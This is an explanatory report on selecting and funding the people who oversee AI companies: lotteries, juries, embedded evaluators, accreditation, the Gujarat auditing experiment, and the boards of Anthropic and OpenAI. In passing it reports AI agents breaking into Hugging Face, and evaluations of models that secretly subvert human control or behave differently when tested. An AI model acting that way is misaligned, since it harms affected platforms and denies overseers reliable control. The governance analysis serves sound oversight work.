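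The Venetian procedure was also slow. It took five days according to a passage quoted in *Demiocracy, Chapter 5* (2024), while a chronicle on a Fordham University website puts Lorenzo Tiepolo's election 17 days after his predecessor's death. An AI company or regulator could use fewer rounds, since Mowbray and Gollmann found that each extra pair made less difference than the last. They also suspect that the complexity was partly for show. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a simpler mix of lottery and voting. The election of its chair starts with a random draw of voters from a pool of volunteers, according to Walsh and Xia's *Lot-based Voting Rules*.

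### Election by jury

In an election by jury, a group of randomly chosen citizens selects officials and then disbands. In the US state of Georgia, grand juries of 16 to 23 citizens already appoint members of some county ethics and election boards. A jury could choose AI evaluators as follows.

1. The organiser draws the jurors by lot and pays them for their time.
2. Candidates present their records and question each other in front of the jury.
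3. Jurors put their own questions to the candidates, then vote by secret ballot.
4. The jury disbands, and the organiser draws a new one for the next appointment.

As with Hamilton's presidential electors, nobody has long to bribe the jurors, and a secret ballot prevents a briber from checking how they voted.

A small jury can still fall under a faction's control by chance. If 40% of the population support a faction, its supporters will form a majority on a jury of 23 about 16% of the time, but on a jury of 101 only about 2% of the time. A larger jury is also riskier to bribe. If each juror has a 5% chance of reporting a bribe, someone who approaches a majority of the jurors has a 46% chance of exposure on the smaller jury (12 jurors) and a 93% chance on the larger one (51 jurors). However, the larger jury requires about four times as many people to give up their time, and each may have less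 opportunity to question the candidates.

A jury does not remove biases that most of the population shares, such as trust in a confident speaker. It can also choose only from the list of candidates it is given, so a company that controlled the list could fill it with allies and still let the jury choose freely. A secret ballot also makes it impossible to hold any particular juror responsible.

### Impartial peer selection

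Evaluators may be the best judges of each other's work, but they may also want the same posts. Suppose 20 evaluators elect four of their own to a panel. An evaluator who wants a seat can improve her chances by not voting for a strong rival. A selection rule is impartial if a person's votes cannot affect their own chance of selection. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because it does not prevent lying to help a friend.

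A simple impartial rule has three steps.

1. A lottery splits the 20 evaluators into two groups of ten.
2. The members of each group nominate people only from the other group.
3. The two people with the most nominations in each group join the panel.

The ambitious member's nominations now affect only the other group's two places, so she gains nothing by passing over a rival. However, the lottery may put too many good people in one group. Even if everyone judges perfectly, the best four evaluators all join the panel only when the lottery puts two of them in each group, which happens 42% of the time. One of them misses out about half the time, and two miss out 9% of the time.

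Impartiality does not stop two people in different groups from agreeing to nominate each other, although the organiser can make this harder by drawing the groups at the last moment and keeping nominations secret. It also does not stop engineers from favouring other engineers, or correct a bias that all 20 evaluators share.

### Federated assemblies

Lotteries can also connect the layers of a permanent body. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting citizens' assemblies join under a parent assembly whose members come from the assemblies below it. Parent assemblies can join under others in the same way. People sign up for the lowest assemblies, which may represent places, issues or identities.

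The selection must meet three conditions. Everyone an assembly represents must have the same chance of serving on it. Each lower assembly must receive, on average, seats in the parent assembly in proportion to its population. And no draw may give a lower assembly fewer seats than its exact proportional share, rounded down.

Suppose three towns have 47,000, 31,000 and 22,000 people, each has an assembly of ten, and the parent assembly also has ten seats. The towns' exact shares are 4.7, 3.1 and 2.2 seats, so they receive at least four, three and two. A lottery gives the remaining seat to one of the towns, with chances of 70%, 10% and 20% respectively. Someone in the largest town has a 10 in 47,000 chance of joining the town assembly, and a member of that assembly has on average a 47% chance of moving up. That person's overall chance of reaching the parent assembly is therefore 1 in 10,000,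 the same as for someone in either of the other towns.

Drawing members by lot removes the magnification in Galam's model. If a faction has 40% support everywhere, it will on average hold 40% of the seats at every level, because no majority takes all the seats. It could still win a majority by luck, which would happen about 17% of the time in a parent assembly of ten. Halpern and colleagues contrast their proposal with pyramidal democracy, in which small groups choose their own delegates, who form groups and choose delegates again. If those groups decided by majority, that system could magnify a faction's support.

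The paper's algorithms provably meet all three conditions when each person belongs to one assembly and the assemblies form a simple hierarchy. For more complicated networks, the researchers ran 6,400 computer tests and found a solution in all but 15, which did not finish. It is still unknown whether a solution always exists.

The main drawback is that someone would have to set up the assemblies, manage them and pay for them, as the researchers acknowledge. An AI company that did all three could gain influence without interfering with the lottery, for example by deciding which assemblies receive money. The researchers suggest redrawing the members at regular intervals, which limits how long a bribed member stays, but a group could still be unlucky in several draws in a row. Federation also does not make the members more competent, so it is better suited to decisions that need public authority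 than to finding specialists.

### Terms, recall, reasons and conflict rules

Simpler rules can limit the damage after a selection has gone wrong.

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | A faction that wins one round of appointments | A bias that every round shares | Honest selectors also need several rounds to remove a faction |
| Recall | An overseer who neglects the job or takes bribes | Capture of the people who can recall overseers | Overseers may avoid unpopular decisions |
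| Published reasons | Decisions that nobody can trace or check | Reasons invented afterwards | Time, and the risk of revealing confidential information |
| Conflict rules | Financial and family ties | Loyalty to former colleagues, or a shared outlook | Fewer qualified candidates |

Suppose a committee has nine selectors and replaces three each year. A faction that starts with no seats and wins every vacancy has three seats after the first year and six, a majority, after the second. This gives others time to notice and respond. If the committee replaced all nine at once, the faction would control it immediately.

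Selectors who cannot limit a term may choose someone for age instead of ability. Venetian doges served for life, and voters reportedly preferred older candidates to reduce the risk of a long reign. The median doge served 11 years before the election procedure of 1268 and six years after it.

Recall needs a high threshold, or a company could start a campaign against an overseer after every critical report. California judges gave harsher sentences during a campaign to recall one of their colleagues, which suggests that a threat to one overseer can influence the others. Conflict-of-interest rules also need limits, because many people who know how to test advanced AI models have worked for the companies that build them. A lifetime ban on former employees would exclude much of the available expertise. A ban on current payments and shares, with a waiting period for former employees, would exclude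 fewer people but would not cover friendships.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people designing human oversight should assume that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He takes six principles from democratic theory. They would apply to a layered body roughly as follows.

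- Justification: selectors and overseers give reasons for their decisions.
- Periodical mandates: they hold their positions for a limited time.
- Collective decisions: no important decision depends on one person.
- Limited competence of institutions: each body has only certain powers, so the one that appoints evaluators might not control their budget.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge decisions, and those who made them have to answer for them.
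- Transparency: outsiders can see how the system works.

These principles address the abuse of power better than they address shared bias, because several people can decide together, publish their reasons and still all make the same mistake.

The principles can also conflict. Collective decisions make bribery harder, but they can leave nobody individually responsible, by Naumov and Tao's definition. Recording each member's vote and reasons would help outsiders hold members to account, but it would also let a briber check that a member had voted as agreed. One possible compromise is to use secret ballots for choosing evaluators and recorded votes for decisions about AI systems. A company then could not easily confirm that it had bought an appointment, and the public could see who had voted to release a dangerous model.

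## Who appoints the outside evaluators of AI companies

In late 2026 the largest AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them, and each company chose its own evaluators. There are three other ways to appoint them. A company could choose from a list of evaluators accredited by a public body; a regulator or an independent fund could assign evaluators to companies; or evaluators could be assigned by lottery.

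Whoever appoints the evaluators can influence their verdict, and so can whoever pays them, decides what they may see and publish, or can dismiss them for bad work. The first row of the table describes current practice, and the other rows describe how alternative schemes would usually work.

| Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can dismiss | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
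| The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The company | The company, by ending the contract or not renewing it | The evaluator, after the company has removed confidential details |
| The company, from an accredited list | Usually the company | The company, above any minimum that the law sets | The company, by switching to another name; the accrediting body, by striking an evaluator off | The evaluator, under rules that the accrediting body can set |
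| A regulator or independent pool | Taxes, a levy or a shared fund | The regulator, if it has legal powers; otherwise the company | The regulator or pool | The evaluator, the regulator or both |
| A lottery | Ideally a shared fund | As for a regulator | Whoever runs the lottery, on fixed grounds | As for a regulator |

### Promises and conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about independent evaluators after a series of incidents. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings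 "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' promises include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it does not explain how the reviews should work, so each company can choose its evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement.

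Evaluators had already set five conditions of their own in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations.

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, which are free to report where they disagree.
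3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and has limited time to do so. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

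More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and over 200 had signed by October. Some of them run evaluation organisations that would gain work if companies followed it. The conditions would remove much of a company's power over its evaluators once they start work, but the company would still appoint them.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and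 Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. CNBC reported in October 2026 that Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

The two companies were already business partners. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its Claude models, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that this partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

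Because of the older business, Accenture could lose more money by publishing a critical report. Suppose it earned $40 million a year from evaluating Anthropic and $200 million a year from helping businesses use Claude. A report that ended the relationship would cost it $240 million a year, six times as much as losing the evaluation work alone. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the precedent of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. However, a large firm with many clients, such as Accenture, can survive the loss of one more easily than a small evaluator that depends on a single contract.

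Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. If that rule covers Faculty, the first embedded evaluator, Faculty has less freedom than Amodei promised.

METR, one of the longer-standing evaluators, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

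### OpenAI and its four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models when they produce an answer. Most of the details below come from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

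| Organisation | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
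| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run. It has also tentatively agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring, but they have not yet settled the scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models do so while OpenAI's staff are using them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*,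 OpenAI will provide code, data, training records and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, risky to share or commercially sensitive, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a safety monitor for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned the monitor.

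Apollo's right to describe these limits is still useful, because without it readers could mistake a report based on a small part of the evidence for a finding that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI also approves individual members of some evaluation teams. This is a form of dismissal, because the company can quietly turn down a particularly critical researcher without ending its agreement with the researcher's organisation. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

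Several AI safety researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

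Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched, according to CNBC. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from staff who are afraid to speak openly.

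By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the evaluation as if it covered only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) explains that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

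thezvi calls the four organisations good choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic lists exactly that check among the purposes of embedded evaluation. A company that sets the scope can choose excellent evaluators and still leave out the question most likely to embarrass it.

### Why companies want to choose

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

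Protecting company secrets is a good reason to check evaluators' backgrounds and limit what they may take away. It is a weaker reason to let the company choose them, since a regulator could apply the same security rules to evaluators it chose. Secrecy is also harder to justify when the secret is evidence of danger. For example, the details of how a company rewards a model in training may be commercially valuable and also the best explanation of why the model lies.

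Companies can also argue that they know who is competent. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the companies during their careers. A regulator without technical staff might appoint evaluators who don't understand what they see. But knowing who is competent doesn't give a company a reason to appoint the evaluators who would find the most faults.

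Letting companies appoint evaluators is also faster. Anthropic named one six days after Amodei's pledge, while a law can take years. But companies have often used their control over timing to rush evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

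### Evaluators who take no fee

An evaluator who takes no money from a company may still depend on its goodwill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR took no payment. The investigation was planned as a two-day visit but took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

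The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's power to withhold future invitations can influence a report, even when the company isn't paying the evaluators.

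METR has disclosed other ties to AI companies. It gets free access to their products, which it says gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some people involved in its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees.

Donations are the main alternative to fees, and they have grown recently. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, and that the same people keep appearing on their boards. For example, one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member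 organisation once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Four organisations that share donors and colleagues may provide fewer than four independent opinions, but this does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

### Choosing from an accredited list

Accreditation sets a minimum standard for the evaluators whom a company may choose. In June 2025 Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed a marketplace of "independent verification organisations", which governments would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

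California has gone furthest. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supported, according to CNBC. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find and to hold to common rules, but being listed does not necessarily prove that an auditor is skilled.

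At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Independent verification organisations are central to the bill, which Fathom helped draft. OpenAI supports that part, but the bill had not become law when CNBC reported on it in October.

Under the European Union's code of practice, AI companies appoint their own outside evaluators. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it describes situations in which independent assessments are required. NPR reports that the Act itself recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

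Accreditation keeps out unqualified evaluators, but a company can still look for the most lenient one on the list. Suppose a state accredits ten competent evaluators, nine of whom would report a certain dangerous flaw. Random assignment would give a 90% chance of a report, but a company that knew which evaluator was lenient could choose that one and avoid a report. Strict evaluators would also lose clients over time, which would encourage leniency.

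### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had an inspection system of this kind for industrial pollution. The law required certain plants to have an environmental audit every year. The regulator approved the auditors, but each plant chose which one to hire and paid the fee. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system made four changes.

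1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The repeated measurements also showed that 59% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that factory chimneys emit. Under the old system, auditors whom the plants had chosen reported that only 7% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had picked a number that would pass.

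Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the plant had not chosen them, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The biggest polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

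The experiment tested the changes only together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors had still earned a low fee and nobody had checked their work, and rechecks with bonuses might have achieved a lot even if plants had continued to choose their auditors.

### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured quantities such as grams of dust in a cubic metre of air, so a second engineer could measure the same chimney and expect a similar result. No such instrument exists for a model's tendency to deceive, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and paying the first a bonus for matching the second would reward caution or imitation.

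Rechecks could still work for the repeatable parts of an evaluation. The company would keep a copy of the model, the evaluator would keep a record of every test, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the first team had misreported five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of retesting at least one of them, rising to about 89% for ten misreported results. For judgements that can't be repeated exactly, a second team could read the same evidence and write its own conclusions before seeing the first team's report.

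The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed roughly the same measurements, so almost any approved auditor could visit any plant. If six AI companies each needed embedded teams for biology, hacking, deception and monitoring, they would need 24 specialised teams at once. Many of the few dozen evaluation organisations cover only one of these areas, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A rule against working for two companies at the same time would make the shortage worse.

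Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that broke the limits. No regulator with comparable power enforces the White House accord, so a company could refuse to admit an assigned evaluator it disliked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that changing the balance of power would require laws that mandate outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

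### A consortium and a common fund

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes pooled funding and a consortium of evaluators. Neither alone would reproduce the whole Gujarat package.

| Arrangement | Does the company lose the choice of evaluator? | Does the company stop paying the evaluator? | Does anyone recheck the work? | Can anyone compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the regulator |
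| Pooled funding only | No | Yes | Only if the fund pays for it | No |
| A consortium only | Only if the consortium assigns its members | Only if it has its own money | Members could check each other | No, though members could refuse to work on bad terms |

A consortium's main advantage is bargaining power. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. A company can replace a single evaluator that turns down a four-day evaluation as too short, but if every qualified evaluator turns it down, the company has to offer more time or release the model without an outside report and explain why.

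But the consortium would also be an intermediate selector, and its members could favour their friends or share blind spots. The overlapping boards that Bak-Coleman describes would make this more likely. Rechecks would be of little use if the second team hoped for lenient treatment when its own work was rechecked. The consortium could reduce this problem by choosing the rechecking team at random and inviting some academics or government specialists from outside its membership.

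Pooled funding protects evaluators only if companies cannot easily stop paying. Suppose six companies each contribute $20 million a year. If one leaves after a critical report, the fund loses a sixth of its income, which it could probably survive. But if contributions depend on revenue and one company provides half the money, its departure would be disastrous, and the fund's managers would know it. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. If contributions remain voluntary, companies could pay several years in advance, so that a company that left could not take back what it had already paid.

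Even a secure fund would not have solved METR's problem in the Hugging Face investigation. METR did not take OpenAI's money, yet it worried about whether it would be invited back. Evaluators would therefore also need a right of entry, either in law or in a contract that obliges the company to admit them for several years.

### What a lottery for AI evaluators might look like

A lottery does not have to treat all evaluators as interchangeable. An organiser could hold a separate draw for each kind of risk.

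1. An accrediting body lists the evaluators who are competent in that area, and publishes its reasons for leaving anyone out.
2. Each evaluator declares its business with the company, its donors and its staff's personal ties. The organiser removes those with serious conflicts.
3. The organiser draws one evaluator for the main assessment and another to recheck part of it.
4. A common fund pays both. Only the organiser can dismiss them, for reasons such as a breach of security or a failed recheck.

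Suppose the list for deception has five evaluators and the company has business with two of them. The organiser then draws from the other three, so if the company hopes for a particular one, it has a one-in-three chance of getting it. If the organiser repeats the draw every year, the chance that the same evaluator serves three years in a row is one in nine. The company is therefore unlikely to build a long relationship with a favourite, but each new evaluator has to spend time learning the company's systems.

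The lottery offers no protection if the company controls the list, or if only one name is left after the organiser removes evaluators with conflicts of interest. When only one qualified evaluator is left, the organiser would do better to appoint it openly and spend its effort on rechecks. The company should be able to object to an evaluator on security grounds, but someone else should rule on the objection. Otherwise the company would have the same veto that OpenAI has over team members.

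Random selection could also be used to choose what evaluators examine. At present the company and the evaluator agree in advance on particular models or training runs, as with METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest run. Suppose a company has 20 large training runs and something has gone wrong in two of them. If the company picks the runs, it can avoid both. If the evaluator draws five at random, it has about a 45% chance of including at least one of the two, and if it draws ten, about 76%. A company could accept random draws without waiting for a law, a fund or a consortium, and it could keep its preferred evaluator.

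## Boards that supervise AI companies

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous but does not decide whether to release it. In most companies, executives decide, under a board of directors elected by shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI each have another body meant to protect the public's interest as well as the shareholders'. Meta, the European Union and the United Nations have set up standing bodies to oversee technology companies or AI in general.

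Three of the five bodies can make decisions that bind a company, while the EU and UN panels can only advise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and one of its committees can delay a model's release. Meta's Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

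In 2023, after a year of interviews, Anthropic's board chose the first trustees who would supervise the company, five people with no financial stake in it. Anthropic said at the time that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees elect and can remove some of the company's directors, and the directors supervise the chief executive. A trustee who thinks Anthropic is taking too much risk therefore has to work through directors, who have to work through managers.

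The trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of a later trustee. Consultation could mean anything from informing the company as a courtesy to giving it an informal veto.

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five founding trustees who remains. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees in October as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive.

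thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founding five included Paul Christiano, who had started a research group on aligning AI with human interests, and none of the current four has a comparable background. Anthropic has defended its choices on other grounds. Its president, Daniela Amodei, praised Stubbs for following evidence against the prevailing wisdom of his field, and Shah praised Bernanke's independence and judgement in the financial crisis.

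This defence has some merit, because trustees choose directors rather than test models, and selectors need not be good evaluators. But trustees without a background in AI risk may struggle to tell which candidates for the board understand it. The directors they had chosen by October included Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Narasimhan's long experience of taking risky products through regulation is relevant, but AI models, unlike medicines, can behave differently when they detect a test.

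### A majority of one

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the Trust fills four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes who held the other three in early October, before the company sold shares to the public. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

A majority of four to three is fragile. If the other three directors oppose a costly safety measure, it passes only if all four of the Trust's directors support it. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only about 66% (0.9⁴).

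The Trust's directors cannot win such a vote when one of their seats is empty. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left three directors on each side. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so during those months he could have settled a tied vote on whether to delay a model. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so the weakness was in how they used their power rather than in the power itself.

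The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But they could replace a director who refused to vote for his dismissal. The threat of removal may matter more than the number of seats, since it gives a director who wants to stay a reason to listen to the trustees.

The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to reverse a decision. Trustees advise the company in private, and the company must tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They may have influenced decisions this way, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

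### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Under the 2023 design, most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained control of more board seats.

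This provision is a reasonable way to correct a bad design, but it is dangerous because shareholders who disliked an expensive delay could in principle agree to take away the Trust's powers. How hard that would be depends on the provision's details. loops did not find the provision in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the share sale, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements.

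Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes two special shares that outrank the publicly traded ones. The Trust holds one and uses it to elect four directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

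Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. If they decide by majority, four founders control more votes than all the public shareholders combined. Small factions could win in a similar way in the earlier examples of tiered voting.

Employees other than the founders have another class of shares that carries votes on a few special matters. thezvi explains that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

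Investors who want quick profits would therefore find it hard to abolish the Trust. Amazon and Google, two of the largest, hold shares without general voting rights. But the people who run and staff the company could overrule the Trust, which is supposed to supervise them. The arrangement works best if the founders remain as cautious as they say they are, but in that case they also need the least supervision.

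### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. On paper it has more power than Anthropic's Trust. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the Foundation can appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time, so it doesn't need the support of directors elected by someone else.

The Foundation's independence is less clear, because its board overlaps with the company's. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on the Foundation board that supervises him. The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, and such nonprofits normally fill their own board vacancies. The Foundation itself announced its most recent appointment, of Paul Christiano.

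A committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security across OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware later reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure, which it completed in October 2025. OpenAI promised them that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not sit on the company's board but could attend all its meetings. This partly answers the criticism, since the chair no longer has a director's duty towards the company's investors. The committee's other three members at the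 time still sat on OpenAI's board. Fortune (2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has never needed to use that power, has used it quietly or has been unwilling to use it.

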